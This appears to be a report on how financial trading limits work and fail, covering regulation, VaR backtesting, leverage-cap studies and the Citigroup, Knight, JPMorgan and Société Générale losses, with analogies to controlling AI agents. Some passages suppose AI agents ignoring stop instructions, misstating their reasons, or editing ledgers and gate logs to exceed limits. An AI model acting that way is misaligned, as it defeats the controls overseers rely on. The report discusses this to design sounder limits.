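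RTS 6 allows a firm to release an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the release, and a designated person must authorize it. A firm must also set limits on instruments, orders, positions and trading venues before it deploys an algorithm. Its market and credit limits must take account of how long it has traded by algorithm.

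In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) requires banks' trading systems to have suitable limits and to prevent erroneous orders. The PRA (2018) asks each bank to keep an inventory of its controls that records each control's current setting, who can change it, and how far they can change it without further authorization. Risk managers must have the power to restrict algorithmic trading, and a team that did not write an algorithm's code must test it. After a kill switch is triggered, only a person may restart trading.

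These rules require certain limits and put them outside the trader's control, but none sets a dollar limit, so each firm chooses its own numbers. A British review of firms that trade with their own money found "significant variation" in how well they complied with RTS 6, according to the law firm CMS.

The EU's markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), found similar variation in 2024 and responded with non-binding guidance, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). The briefing extends the idea of a hard limit, adding that traders must not be able to avoid one by splitting up an order. Overriding a soft block should take some effort, such as retyping the order's details. On AI, ESMA warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a materially different model that nobody has tested. It also expects firms to be able to explain how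 AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

### A hard limit on a soft number

The $5 million order limit is easy to enforce because an order's value is its price times its quantity. The $300,000 VaR limit is harder to enforce because somebody has to estimate the VaR.

One common way to estimate a desk's value at risk (VaR) is to calculate what its current holdings would have gained or lost on each of the past 500 trading days. Suppose the six largest losses are $610,000, $480,000, $390,000, $330,000, $300,000 and $280,000. Losses exceed $280,000 on five of the 500 days, or 1%, so the desk's one-day 99% VaR is $280,000.

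Suppose all six losses came from one turbulent month almost two years ago. When that month drops out of the 500-day window, the same calculation might give $140,000. The desk could then double its holdings and still be within its limit, even though nobody has raised or overridden the limit and the shares are no safer than they were the week before. A change of method can have the same effect. JPMorgan's investment office adopted a new VaR model that roughly halved its estimate in early 2012, shortly before its "London Whale" losses.

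So a hard limit can still depend on a self-assessment, though usually the bank's rather than the trader's, since risk managers normally run the model. That offers some protection, but the bank also gains from a low estimate. Banks may use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses, and a lower estimate lets them hold less. Bank supervisors therefore want evidence from outside the model.

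### Counting the bad days

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from many countries, sets standards that national regulators then adopt. Its main test of a risk model is backtesting. Under its *Internal models approach*, a bank compares its 99% VaR for each of the past 250 trading days, about a year, with that day's result. A day counts as an "exception" if the loss exceeds the VaR. It also counts as one if the result or the estimate is missing, so a bank can't improve its score by losing data.

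The bank compares its risk estimate with two versions of each day's result. The actual result includes trades made during the day, while the hypothetical result shows what the previous evening's holdings would have gained or lost if nobody had traded. The test uses the larger of the two counts of exceptions. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that the actual result alone could mislead, because trading during the day can cause losses that the model was not built to predict. Both versions leave out fees, since steady fee income could hide a faulty model.

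If the model is right, each day has a 1% chance of an exception, and 250 days should produce 2.5 on average. If the days are also independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The chance of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. Adding the probabilities for zero to four exceptions gives 89.2%.

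The Committee calls zero to four exceptions the green zone, five to nine the amber zone (often called yellow), and ten or more the red zone. A correct model therefore falls in the green zone 89.2% of the time, in the amber zone 10.8% of the time, and in the red zone about 0.025% of the time, or once in 4,000 years of testing. The next table adds incorrect models, such as one with 98% true coverage, which has exceptions on 2% of days instead of 1%.

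| True coverage | Average exceptions a year | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.025% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A red result is strong evidence against a model, but a green result is only weak evidence for it. A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate still gets a green result 44% of the time. The Committee uses three zones because no single cutoff would both accept nearly all correct models and reject nearly all wrong ones.

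The penalty grows with the number of exceptions. The bank multiplies its modeled capital requirement by 1.5 in the green zone, by 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone, and by 2 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also forbid the model. The first increase, from 1.5 to 1.70, is about 13%, which roughly corrects the error that five exceptions suggest. Five exceptions in 250 days imply that the model's loss estimate covers 98% of days, and if daily results follow a normal distribution, the 99% loss is about 13% larger than the 98% loss.

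The backtest counts exceptions and ignores their size. A bank whose losses exceed its VaR four times is in the green zone whether each excess is $1,000 or $1 billion. Basel's capital requirement now depends on expected shortfall, which reflects the size of losses, but the backtest still uses VaR.

### How a desk loses its model

The Basel Committee also requires each trading desk to backtest VaR at both 99% and 97.5%. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions at 99% in the past year, or more than 30 at 97.5%, the bank has to stop using its own model to calculate capital for that desk and use the standardized approach, a formula written by regulators that usually requires more capital.

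This test is lenient. A correct model would fail the 99% part about once in 500,000 years, while a model with only 95% coverage would pass it 51.8% of the time. If daily results are normally distributed, the second model's VaR is about 29% too low, and it would rarely fail the 97.5% part. A stricter test would fail more correct models, which matters because a bank may have dozens of desks. If the cutoff were five exceptions, a bank with 50 desks would have about five fail every year even if all 50 models were correct.

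A second test checks whether the risk model and the desk are valuing the same portfolio. Each day the bank compares the profit or loss that the risk model calculates with the hypothetical result from the desk's own pricing systems. For a green result, the rank correlation between the two series over 250 days must be above 0.80 and their distributions must be similar. A correlation below 0.70 puts the desk in the red zone, and it can no longer use its model even if it had no exceptions. The test can catch a model that omits an important source of risk before that risk has caused a loss.

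Banks repeat the desk tests every quarter. A desk that has lost permission to use its model regains it only after a green result on the second test and a year of acceptable backtesting. If the desks that still qualify account for less than 10% of the bank's market risk capital requirement, the bank can no longer use internal models for any desk.

A desk that fails a test can keep trading, though the higher capital requirement may make its business less attractive. The bank may rely on its own risk estimate only while that estimate agrees with market results, under a test that the bank did not design. An AI agent's operator could apply the same principle by letting the agent's stated confidence widen its operating limits only while an outside check shows that confidence to be accurate.

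### How much data the test needs

A year of daily results is enough to reveal a badly wrong model, but not a slightly wrong one. Distinguishing 99% coverage from 98%, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, takes roughly 1,600 trading days, or more than six years. Estimates of rarer losses are even harder to test. Losses should exceed a 99.9% VaR about once in four years. If the true rate were five times higher, a bank would still have a 29% chance of seeing no such losses in a year.

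These figures assume the days are independent. In practice, market turbulence lasts for weeks and exceptions cluster, so 250 days contain less information than 250 independent trials.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced guidance from 2011. If a bank has to use a model before validating it, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. It also recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. The guidance covers statistical estimates such as VaR but not simple fixed rules, which would include a cap on order size. It is not enforceable, although supervisors can still act against unsafe practices.

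The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. The agencies promised to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, but the request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

AI agents also make it harder to collect a valid track record. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind the existing rules, namely that the logic of a decision is written down, that the firm's books record the system's state, and that a validated system gives the same output for the same input until someone deliberately changes it. Agents built on language models break all three, because their explanations can misstate why they acted, they keep memories outside the firm's books,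 and they can respond differently to identical inputs.

An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day would produce 250 results in a few hours, much faster than a VaR model does. But if all the decisions rely on the same mistaken belief, they are closer to one observation than to 250. Ren and colleagues point out that a vendor can update a hosted model without the firm's involvement, so the version the firm validated may not be the one running. If the vendor changes the model every three months, a daily test like Basel's would collect only about 60 results on each version.

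## Experiments on limits with human traders

A firm that tightens its limits after a bad year can't easily tell whether the limits or a calmer market improved its later results. Finding out requires comparing two similar groups of traders, only one of which faces the limits. Regulators have created such groups by capping borrowing in one place but not elsewhere, and economists have created them in the laboratory.

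### The 2010 cap on borrowing

People who trade currencies from home often borrow most of the money from their broker. Someone who puts up $1,000 and takes a $100,000 position has *leverage* of 100:1, and a 1% move in the wrong direction wipes out the stake. In October 2010, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) capped leverage for American customers at 50:1 on major currencies and 20:1 on others. Brokers had to enforce the cap, so traders could not exceed it. European regulators continued to let brokers offer higher leverage.

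Heimer and Simsek (2017), in *Should Retail Investors' Leverage Be Limited?*, compared 1,193 American traders with 1,479 Europeans from May 2010 to April 2011. A social network for traders had collected the records directly from brokers, so traders could not hide their losses. Before the leverage cap, the two groups were about the same age, traded about as often, and used leverage above 50:1 on 15% to 20% of their trades.

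The study's method, *difference-in-differences*, subtracts the change among the Europeans from the change among the Americans. The average American portfolio lost 17% a month before the cap and 10% after it, an improvement of 7 points. European portfolios improved by 3 points over the same period without a cap, from a 15% loss to a 12% loss. The estimated effect of the cap is the difference between the two improvements, about 5 points when calculated from the unrounded figures.

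This is good evidence that the cap caused the change, because the traders didn't choose their group and would have needed foreign identity papers and a foreign bank account to switch. Trading volumes in the two groups moved together before October 2010 and diverged immediately afterwards. Americans who used little leverage saw no significant change in their returns, so it is less likely that some other American event was responsible. However, this was a single event, and the same rules also required brokers to register with the CFTC.

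Trading volume fell by 23% relative to the European group. The number of trades fell by only about 10%, which implies that the average trade became about 15% smaller. The effect on volume was much weaker from February 2011.

The cap helped the traders with the highest leverage most. Before the cap, the fifth of American traders with the most leverage lost 44% a month. The cap improved their returns by about 18 points relative to traders with low leverage. Heimer and Simsek report this as a 40% reduction in losses, but it still leaves a loss of about 26% a month. At that rate, a $1,000 account would hold about $164 after six months, compared with $31 at the old rate.

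Most of the improvement came from lower trading costs. Brokers charged a small percentage of each position, typically 0.02% to 0.05%. At the lowest rate, the charge on a $100,000 position is $20, or 2% of a $1,000 stake, and halving the position halves the charge. At that rate, costs account for about 60% of the heaviest borrowers' losses.

The CFTC had also, in effect, tested a warning in January 2010, when it announced that it wanted to cap leverage at 10:1 to protect customers. Google searches for "forex leverage" reached a two-year peak, but Heimer and Simsek found no significant change in trading volume, leverage or returns. A public announcement is a weaker test than a soft limit, because a soft limit warns a particular trader about a particular order.

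### Smaller positions or better decisions

A cap on position size could reduce losses even if traders chose their trades as badly as before. In *Doing Less with More*, an early version of their 2022 paper, Heimer and Imas tested whether traders' choices improved. They calculated the return on each trade as if the trader had borrowed nothing and paid no fees, so that a smaller position wouldn't improve the result by itself.

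The study used about 270,000 trades by 480 American and 589 European traders in the three months around the leverage cap. American returns improved by 0.019 percentage points per trade, or about 1% of the trader's stake at 50:1 leverage. This improvement was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as large up to one time in ten. Among traders who had used leverage of 50:1 or more, returns improved by 0.025 to 0.036 points, and the evidence was stronger.

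Heimer and Imas attribute the improvement to a weaker *disposition effect*, the tendency to sell winners too early and losers too late. Selling a loser is unpleasant because it makes the loss final. A trader who can borrow more can pursue a new opportunity and put off the sale, while one who has reached a cap must sell something first. After the cap, the disposition effect fell by about 13% to 15% in trades that Americans closed by hand, but didn't change significantly in trades that closed automatically at a price the trader had set earlier.

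Most of these traders held only one position at a time, so their records can't directly show anyone keeping a losing position while buying something else. Heimer and Imas therefore ran an online experiment with 84 people. Each received 2,000 units of play money, which they could exchange for a small cash payment, and traded six assets over 30 rounds. Some could borrow another 500 units. They finished with about 200 units less on average than the others, and their disposition effect was six percentage points higher.

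The experiment gives stronger evidence that borrowing hurt results than of why it did. Across all participants, access to borrowing lowered the rate of selling losers by only two points, which could easily be chance. The difference was clear only among people who chose to borrow, who may have been different kinds of traders to begin with. The stakes were also tiny, since 200 units were worth 80 cents. The published paper, *Biased by Choice* (Heimer and Imas, 2022), reports the same pattern in two separate experimental settings.

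Taken with the cost figures, the evidence that limits reduce position sizes is much stronger than the evidence that they improve decisions. This is roughly what one would expect, since a limit on how much a trader can stake contains no information about which trades are good.

### Moving the risk elsewhere

A trader who wants more risk than a leverage cap allows can look for a riskier asset. In *The leverage substitution*, Pelster (2022) studied this response after ESMA capped leverage on contracts for difference in August 2018. These contracts pay out according to an asset's price without the customer owning the asset. On the platform he studied, maximum leverage for individual shares fell from 10:1 to 5:1. He compared 28,694 of the platform's customers in the European Union with 21,002 elsewhere.

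The risk of a position, measured by the typical size of its price swings, is

position risk = asset risk × leverage.

Average leverage among the EU customers fell 29%, from 6.6 to 4.7. But they also moved into shares whose prices swing more, by about 7% of the average. Multiplying the two changes gives 0.71 × 1.07 = 0.76, so the risk of a typical position fell by about 24% instead of 29%. On this rough calculation, the switch to riskier shares undid about a sixth of the cap's effect. Customers also traded cryptocurrencies more often, and some traders on internet forums discussed moving to foreign brokers that were exempt from the rules.

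On average, the EU customers took less risk and earned higher returns after the cap. But those who had used high leverage before it substituted more than the others, and their returns didn't improve. In the American case, the heaviest borrowers gained most. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the caps, products and brokers all differed, but the EU result shows that a limit can improve average outcomes without helping the people it was mainly meant for.

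Signs of substitution also appeared in the American data. In *Leverage Constraints, Profitability, and Risk-Shifting*, Heimer found that traders' average losses fell after the 2010 cap but the volatility of their returns did not, because they traded more on days with high expected market volatility. Heimer and Simsek's evidence on the volatility of returns was mixed but leaned towards a fall.

A limit on the product of leverage and asset risk would stop both kinds of substitution, but like a VaR limit, it would depend on someone's estimate of the risk.

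### Automatic exits and reminders

Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2017), in *The Causal Effect of Stop-Loss and Take-Gain Orders on the Disposition Effect*, tested limits that traders set for themselves, whereas the leverage caps came from regulators. They recruited 72 students in Konstanz, Germany, and divided them into three groups of 24. Everyone could trade six assets for about 30 rounds. In each round an asset's price rose by 6% or fell by 5%. Each asset had its own fixed chance of rising, from 40% to 60%, which the students didn't know.

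Holding on to losers is a mistake in this design because an asset that has fallen a long way probably has a low chance of rising. A student who doesn't mind risk and initially thinks all six assets equally promising should hold only the one with the highest price.

One group of students traded by hand. A second group also set a lower and an upper price limit for each asset it bought, and the computer sold the asset when its price reached either limit. A third, the reminder group, set limits in the same way, but the computer only told them when the price reached a limit and left the sale to them. The groups faced the same price movements.

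Fischbacher and colleagues measured the disposition effect as the share of chances to sell a winning holding that a student took, minus the same share for losing holdings. A positive number means the student sold winners more readily than losers.

| | By hand | Automatic sales | Reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of winners sold | 14.1% | 14.6% | 13.8% |
| Share of losers sold | 5.9% | 25.2% | 5.0% |
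| Disposition effect | 0.082 | −0.106 | 0.088 |

Students with automatic sales sold losing positions about four times as readily as those trading by hand, while sales of winning positions hardly changed. Reminders did not detectably help the students who received them, even though these students had also made a plan and the reminders arrived at the right moment. The later discussion of records of agents in use includes a similar result for AI traders with automatic exits.

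In this report's terms, the reminder is a soft limit. The automatic sale is harder to classify because students set the limit themselves. They chose their own prices, could change them in any round, and could buy the asset back immediately at no cost. The automatic sale differed from the reminder in its default, since a student who did nothing sold the asset instead of keeping it.

The samples are small. Seven students in the automatic group never set a limit, so automatic sales can't explain their average disposition effect of −0.078, which was nearly as low as that of the students who did. The reminder group also traded in a separate session, so students weren't randomly assigned to it the way they were to the other two groups.

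A much larger study suggests that traders often undo automatic exits when they can. *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023) examined about 190,000 customers of a broker that requires automatic exit prices for both losses and gains on every position but lets customers change them. Most planned to accept a smaller loss than the gain they hoped for, but they moved the loss limit further away when they were losing and sold before reaching their target when they were winning. Because every customer had to set exits, the records can't show whether people would have done even worse without them.

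Heimer and colleagues also ran experiments that offered 2,621 people a series of fair bets that they could stop at any time. Some people first set binding limits on their gains and losses, and others set limits they could ignore. People were more willing to start betting when offered binding limits than when offered none, and those with optional limits were just as willing as those with binding ones. Most people with optional limits then broke them. An optional limit can therefore encourage someone to take a risk without protecting them from it. Similarly, a company could decide to deploy an AI agent because the agent's prompt tells it when to stop, but the agent might not obey.

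### Confident traders

Overconfidence plausibly explains why people borrow too much, and if so, a cap would most help the traders who judge themselves least accurately. Heimer (2015), in *Give 'em Enough Rope?*, looked for this pattern in the American data. He had no direct measure of confidence, so he used three substitutes: trading often while losing money, reacting strongly to large price movements, and holding a central position in the social network, since psychologists have linked social prominence to overconfidence.

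On most versions of these measures, the traders he classed as overconfident gained more from the cap. The socially prominent ones improved by about 0.2% of their stake per trade, though this result was significant only at the 10% level. A person can also be well connected or lose money often without overestimating their chances.

None of these studies asked traders how likely each trade was to succeed and then used the answer to control their trading. A direct test would give some traders a fixed cap and others a cap that shrank when their stated confidence was low, while keeping the average amount of trading equal between the two groups. It would also need to check whether traders overstated their confidence once they learned that higher confidence raised their limit.

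### Risk managers at banks

Most participants in these studies were retail customers or students. Bank traders have more training, risk other people's money and work under managers who can dismiss them, so the effects may differ in size for them.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied American bank holding companies, which are the parent companies of banks. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk managers were. During the 2008 financial crisis, companies that had scored higher beforehand had lower *tail risk* (exposure to rare, very large losses), fewer bad loans and better results. Across 1995 to 2010, higher scores were also followed by lower tail risk.

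This evidence is more relevant to the worst losses than the leverage studies, which mostly measured averages. But banks were not randomly assigned strong or weak risk managers. A cautious board might both hire powerful risk managers and avoid dangerous loans, in which case the managers would get credit for the board's caution.

Ellul and Yerramilli reduce this problem in the 2010 version of their paper by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes permanent differences in caution between companies. They also adjust for size, profitability, corporate governance, how closely the chief executive's pay follows performance, and the possibility that past risk led a company to change its controls. The result could still come from a board that became more cautious one year and strengthened its risk managers as part of that change. The index also measures the standing of a whole department,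 so it can't separate the effect of hard limits from the effect of risk managers persuading traders to take less risk.

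## Trading losses that limits failed to stop

After a large trading loss, regulators or the bank's own inspectors often publish an account of what happened. These accounts show which limits applied to a trade and what each one did, information that an index of a bank's risk management can't provide. One of the most detailed covers Citigroup's London trading arm, which sold $1.4 billion of European shares by mistake on 2 May 2022. Two British regulators investigated the error: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which oversees the safety of banks.

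### A $58 million order

A client had asked to sell futures on a world share index, and a trader at the bank wanted to offset part of the resulting risk by selling $58 million of European shares. The order screen had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a European index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so this created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 companies.

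The trader did check the total. The box they looked at normally multiplied the number of units by the index's last closing price, but the price feed was down and the software used −1 instead. The box showed −58,000,000, which looked right to someone expecting 58 million. Other boxes on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 65 were hard blocks and the rest soft. Only the first 18 lines were visible, and the trader could override every soft block without scrolling down. The soft-block warning for baskets worth more than $100 million was at the bottom of the list and, without the price feed, didn't show the total value. The trader overrode all the soft blocks, then clicked "OK" on a final box that gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion.

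The orders went to an algorithm that sells in small slices over the day. An index of European shares outside Britain was soon just over 4% below its previous close. At 09:07 the trader opened a separate risk system to check a junior colleague's booking. The trader expected to see a bet of about $1.1 billion on rising prices, but saw an $800 million bet on falling prices that was growing quickly. The trader found the mistake and cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades and later paid £61.6 million in fines.

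The regulators' summaries differ slightly on how much the controls stopped. The PRA counted $196 billion passed on from the order screen, which implies that $248 billion was blocked. The FCA's press release (2024) gave $189 billion passed on and $255 billion blocked. The $7 billion difference consists of orders that left the order screen but were rejected by the next system because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday. The FCA's full notice gives the whole sequence.

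| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on the order screen | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the algorithmic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent for execution | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after execution began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

### The missing limit on the basket

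The order screen had a hard limit of $2 billion per company. Across 349 companies, that allowed a basket of up to $698 billion, more than the trader had entered by mistake. Three days after the error, Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million per company, which still allowed a basket of $87 billion.

Since 2013, Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of a basket, which was $4 billion by the time of the error. This limit would have rejected the whole $444 billion order, but Citigroup didn't add it to the London desk's version of the same software until 11 days after the error. The $4 billion limit is 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so it would stop another error of this size but not an order ten times the intended size.

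A second hard limit, which blocked any order for more than 95% of a company's average daily trading volume, would also have stopped everything if it had applied to orders sent to the bank's algorithms. It covered only orders that bypassed them, and the screen had only a soft limit of 30% for the rest.

Another control had become too loose. It suspended sales of a share once the price had moved a set percentage since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing more than usual, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Both regulators concluded that the 5% setting would have reduced the amount sold.

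### Unanswered alerts

The team that normally watched these orders was on leave. The desk covering for it received 284 alerts, each about an order worth more than $25 million, and passed none of them on. Its staff were answering clients' questions about the falling market, and phoning other desks and reading the newswires to find out why it was falling. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

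Earlier problems described by the PRA make this look less like bad luck. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk clicked through a similar pop-up and sent out a basket with the wrong price limits. The trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. People who often see a warning when nothing is wrong will probably stop reading it. Internal auditors reported the same year that nobody was monitoring how traders in a related business overrode soft blocks.

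Some of the bank's other limits were also weaker than they seemed. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in equity derivatives made about 985 changes to a size limit on their quoting system without the required approval, including 31 increases. In January 2021 a software change accidentally switched off a check for duplicate orders. Nobody noticed until May, when an exchange spotted the problem after Citigroup's system sent it more than a million orders for one share at about 600 a second. A limit stays outside a trader's control only if the trader can't change its setting and somebody regularly checks that it is still on.

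### Knight Capital's disconnected limit

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the firm by the US market regulator, the SEC, traces its $460 million loss to a routine software update. In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the market, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that had once switched that program on.

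The old program originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the system without retesting the program. On 1 August 2012, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which sent new orders for each of them without stopping. In 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades and ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and $3.15 billion of short positions in others.

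These positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average pace that morning, Knight would have passed that limit in about a second. If its software had stopped trading there, and if the losses had been in proportion, the error would have cost around $140,000. But nothing connected the limit to the system that sent the orders. Knight relied on people to watch a screen that didn't display the limits and that fell behind when trading was heavy. (A hard stop at $2 million might have interrupted legitimate trading too, because the account held positions from several sources.)

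Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened but couldn't tell where they were coming from. While trying to fix the problem, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old program there too. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning the fault before trading began, but these were not designed as alerts and staff didn't generally read them.

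One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses exceeded a limit. So Knight, like Citigroup, already had a suitable kind of control elsewhere in the firm. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a desk accidentally used test data to quote live prices, but it changed only the system involved. Its compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls against the market access rule and concluded that the controls complied. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight, the agency's first under that rule.

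### JPMorgan's new risk model

Unlike Knight, whose limit had no effect on its trading, JPMorgan had several working limits, but it changed the most important measure. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, built up such large positions in credit derivatives that other traders nicknamed one of its staff the "London Whale". These contracts gain or lose value as companies seem more or less likely to default on their debts. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

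In January 2012 the office exceeded its $95 million VaR limit, and its trades pushed the whole bank over a separate limit of $125 million. Senior executives temporarily raised the bank's limit to $140 million. At the end of the month the office switched to a new VaR model, which cut its VaR estimate from $132 million to $66 million. This put the same positions well within the office's limit, and the office then added more.

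JPMorgan's own task force reported in 2013 that the new model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and that one formula mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change of 10 by the average, 105, gives 9.5%, but dividing it by the sum, 210, gives 4.8%. The error therefore made markets look about half as volatile as they were. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May 2012 and raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

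The office's incentives matter even if nobody made this mistake on purpose. If the error had doubled the estimate, traders would have had to sell, and they would probably have looked for the cause at once. Because it halved the estimate, they had more room under the limit and less reason to look.

Other measures did show the danger. The office exceeded its limit on sensitivity to credit prices by 100% in January and by more than 1,000% in mid-April. It breached its limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. These were soft limits in practice, because a breach led to discussion or a request for a higher limit, and the traders could carry on in the meantime.

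### Société Générale's invented trades

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at Société Générale in Paris, worked on a desk with a net position limit of €125 million. By 18 January 2008 he had secretly bet €49 billion on rising European share indices, nearly 400 times that limit. The bank discovered the position two days later and lost €6.4 billion closing it. Kerviel had also hidden €1.5 billion of profits from the previous year, which reduced the overall loss to €4.9 billion.

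Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal inspectors, explains how Kerviel concealed the bet. He entered fictitious trades in the opposite direction to his real ones, so the two cancelled out when the bank calculated his net position (purchases minus sales). He often chose trades with start dates well in the future, because banks didn't usually confirm these with the other party until a few days before they started. He cancelled each one before confirmation was due and replaced it with another. The inspectors found 947 fictitious trades of this kind.

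He also had to hide his profits. In one case he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares in a solar company at €63 and selling the same number at €53. This pair of invented trades left no position but created a false loss of €22.7 million. The inspectors found 115 such pairs.

Kerviel's manager checked the desk's net position against its limit, as the job required, and it always appeared to comply. A limit on the gross position, which adds purchases and sales together, would have been much harder to evade, because each fictitious trade would have increased the reported figure. *Risk* magazine's *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds* notes that the bank did not monitor gross positions or trades that were later cancelled or changed. It also counts 93 alerts that Kerviel's trades set off, but staff were too ready to accept his explanations.

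Some of the evidence came from records that Kerviel couldn't alter. The derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to the bank with questions in November 2007, and at the end of the year Kerviel's main account showed €1.3 billion more cash than it should have. For 2007 he declared €25 million in profits from a strategy that, by the inspectors' calculation, had earned about €3 million. His manager, who was new to running a trading desk, hadn't examined the cash or the profits in detail. An assistant in the department that was supposed to check Kerviel's trades had entered almost 15% of the false ones. The inspectors suspected collusion but couldn't confirm it.

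Kerviel could evade the limit because he could write to the records that the bank used to measure his position. An AI agent that can edit the ledger or log its gate reads could exceed its limit in the same way, even without meaning to deceive anyone. If a refund agent with a daily limit of $5,000 wrongly marks $2,000 of completed refunds as cancelled, the gate will let it pay out $7,000 that day.

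### Causes of failure

The four losses had five main causes, and each firm suffered from more than one of them.

| Cause | Examples | A stronger control |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on the quantity that mattered | Citigroup's London baskets, Knight's total exposure, Société Générale's gross positions | A hard limit on the total |
| A limit set too loose | Citigroup's $2 billion per company and 15% price move | A limit based on normal orders, with a date for review |
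| A limit that people could override | Citigroup's soft blocks, JPMorgan's repeated breaches | A hard limit, or approval by someone outside the desk |
| A measure that people could change | JPMorgan's VaR, Société Générale's net position | A measure based on records the trader can't alter, with independent checks of the model |
| An alert or limit that nobody acted on | Citigroup's 284 alerts, Knight's $2 million limit, Société Générale's 93 alerts | Trading that stops automatically until someone responds |

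A measure that people can change is the most dangerous of these, because the limit appears to be working. At Citigroup and Knight, somebody looking at the right screen could have seen the problem within minutes, but Kerviel's manager looked at the desk's limit regularly and saw nothing wrong.

Better self-assessment would not have helped much in at least three of the cases. Citigroup's trader was sure of the order at every step before it went out, Knight's old program had no estimate of its own reliability, and Kerviel knew what he was doing and lied about it. At JPMorgan, the trader nicknamed the Whale warned his superiors about the size of the positions, but the office kept adding to them.

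### Losses that leave no record

We can't use these cases to estimate how often limits fail, because the limits failed in all of them. Suppose traders make 1,000 dangerous errors in a year. Whether limits stop 990 of them or only 500, investigators report only on the errors that got through. To find the failure rate, we would also need to know how many errors the limits stopped, and firms seldom publish their records of blocked orders.

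Firms may make little use of those records themselves. In 2020 the PRA asked banks to look at their own history of incidents and near misses when deciding which controls to automate. When it reviewed Citigroup's response in January 2022, three months before the error, it found that the bank hadn't addressed this.

The published record also leaves out some failures. Kerviel was €1.5 billion ahead at the end of 2007, after the bank's limits had failed to restrain him for a year. If he had closed his positions and stopped then, there might never have been a report. Case reports omit good trades that limits blocked, so they understate the cost of limits. A trader who doubts an order and deletes it leaves even less evidence than a hard block does, so the cases can't show how often self-assessment works either.

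Hindsight is another problem. A large bank has thousands of controls, and after any loss an investigator can think of one more that would have prevented it. The criticism of Citigroup is more convincing than most because its New York desk had been using the missing limit for nine years.

### The Citigroup blocks that held

Citigroup's case is unusual because the regulators recorded the controls that worked as well as those that didn't. The pop-up showed the same trader both hard and soft blocks. The trader overrode every soft block, but the hard blocks stopped 58 orders worth 56% of the basket. The trader believed the order was correct and would presumably have overridden the hard blocks too if the software had allowed it. This is strong evidence that a hard limit can hold when the person it restrains is confidently wrong, though the comparison is imperfect because the hard blocks applied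 only to the largest orders.

The orders still active when the trader cancelled are a better guide to the loss prevented than the $248 billion, because the market could never have absorbed sales on that scale and the algorithm was selling slowly. About $25 billion of orders could still have executed that day. Citigroup lost about 3.4% of the value of the shares it did sell. At the same rate, selling the full $25 billion would have cost around $840 million, and probably more, since further selling would have pushed prices down.

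The Citigroup trader's correction may have saved several hundred million dollars. Knight built up its unwanted positions at roughly $150 million a minute, against Citigroup's $100 million, but took three times as long to stop. Citigroup's trader found the error because a separate system that measured the desk's actual position showed an unexpected figure, not because they felt unsure about the order.

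## How well language models know what they know

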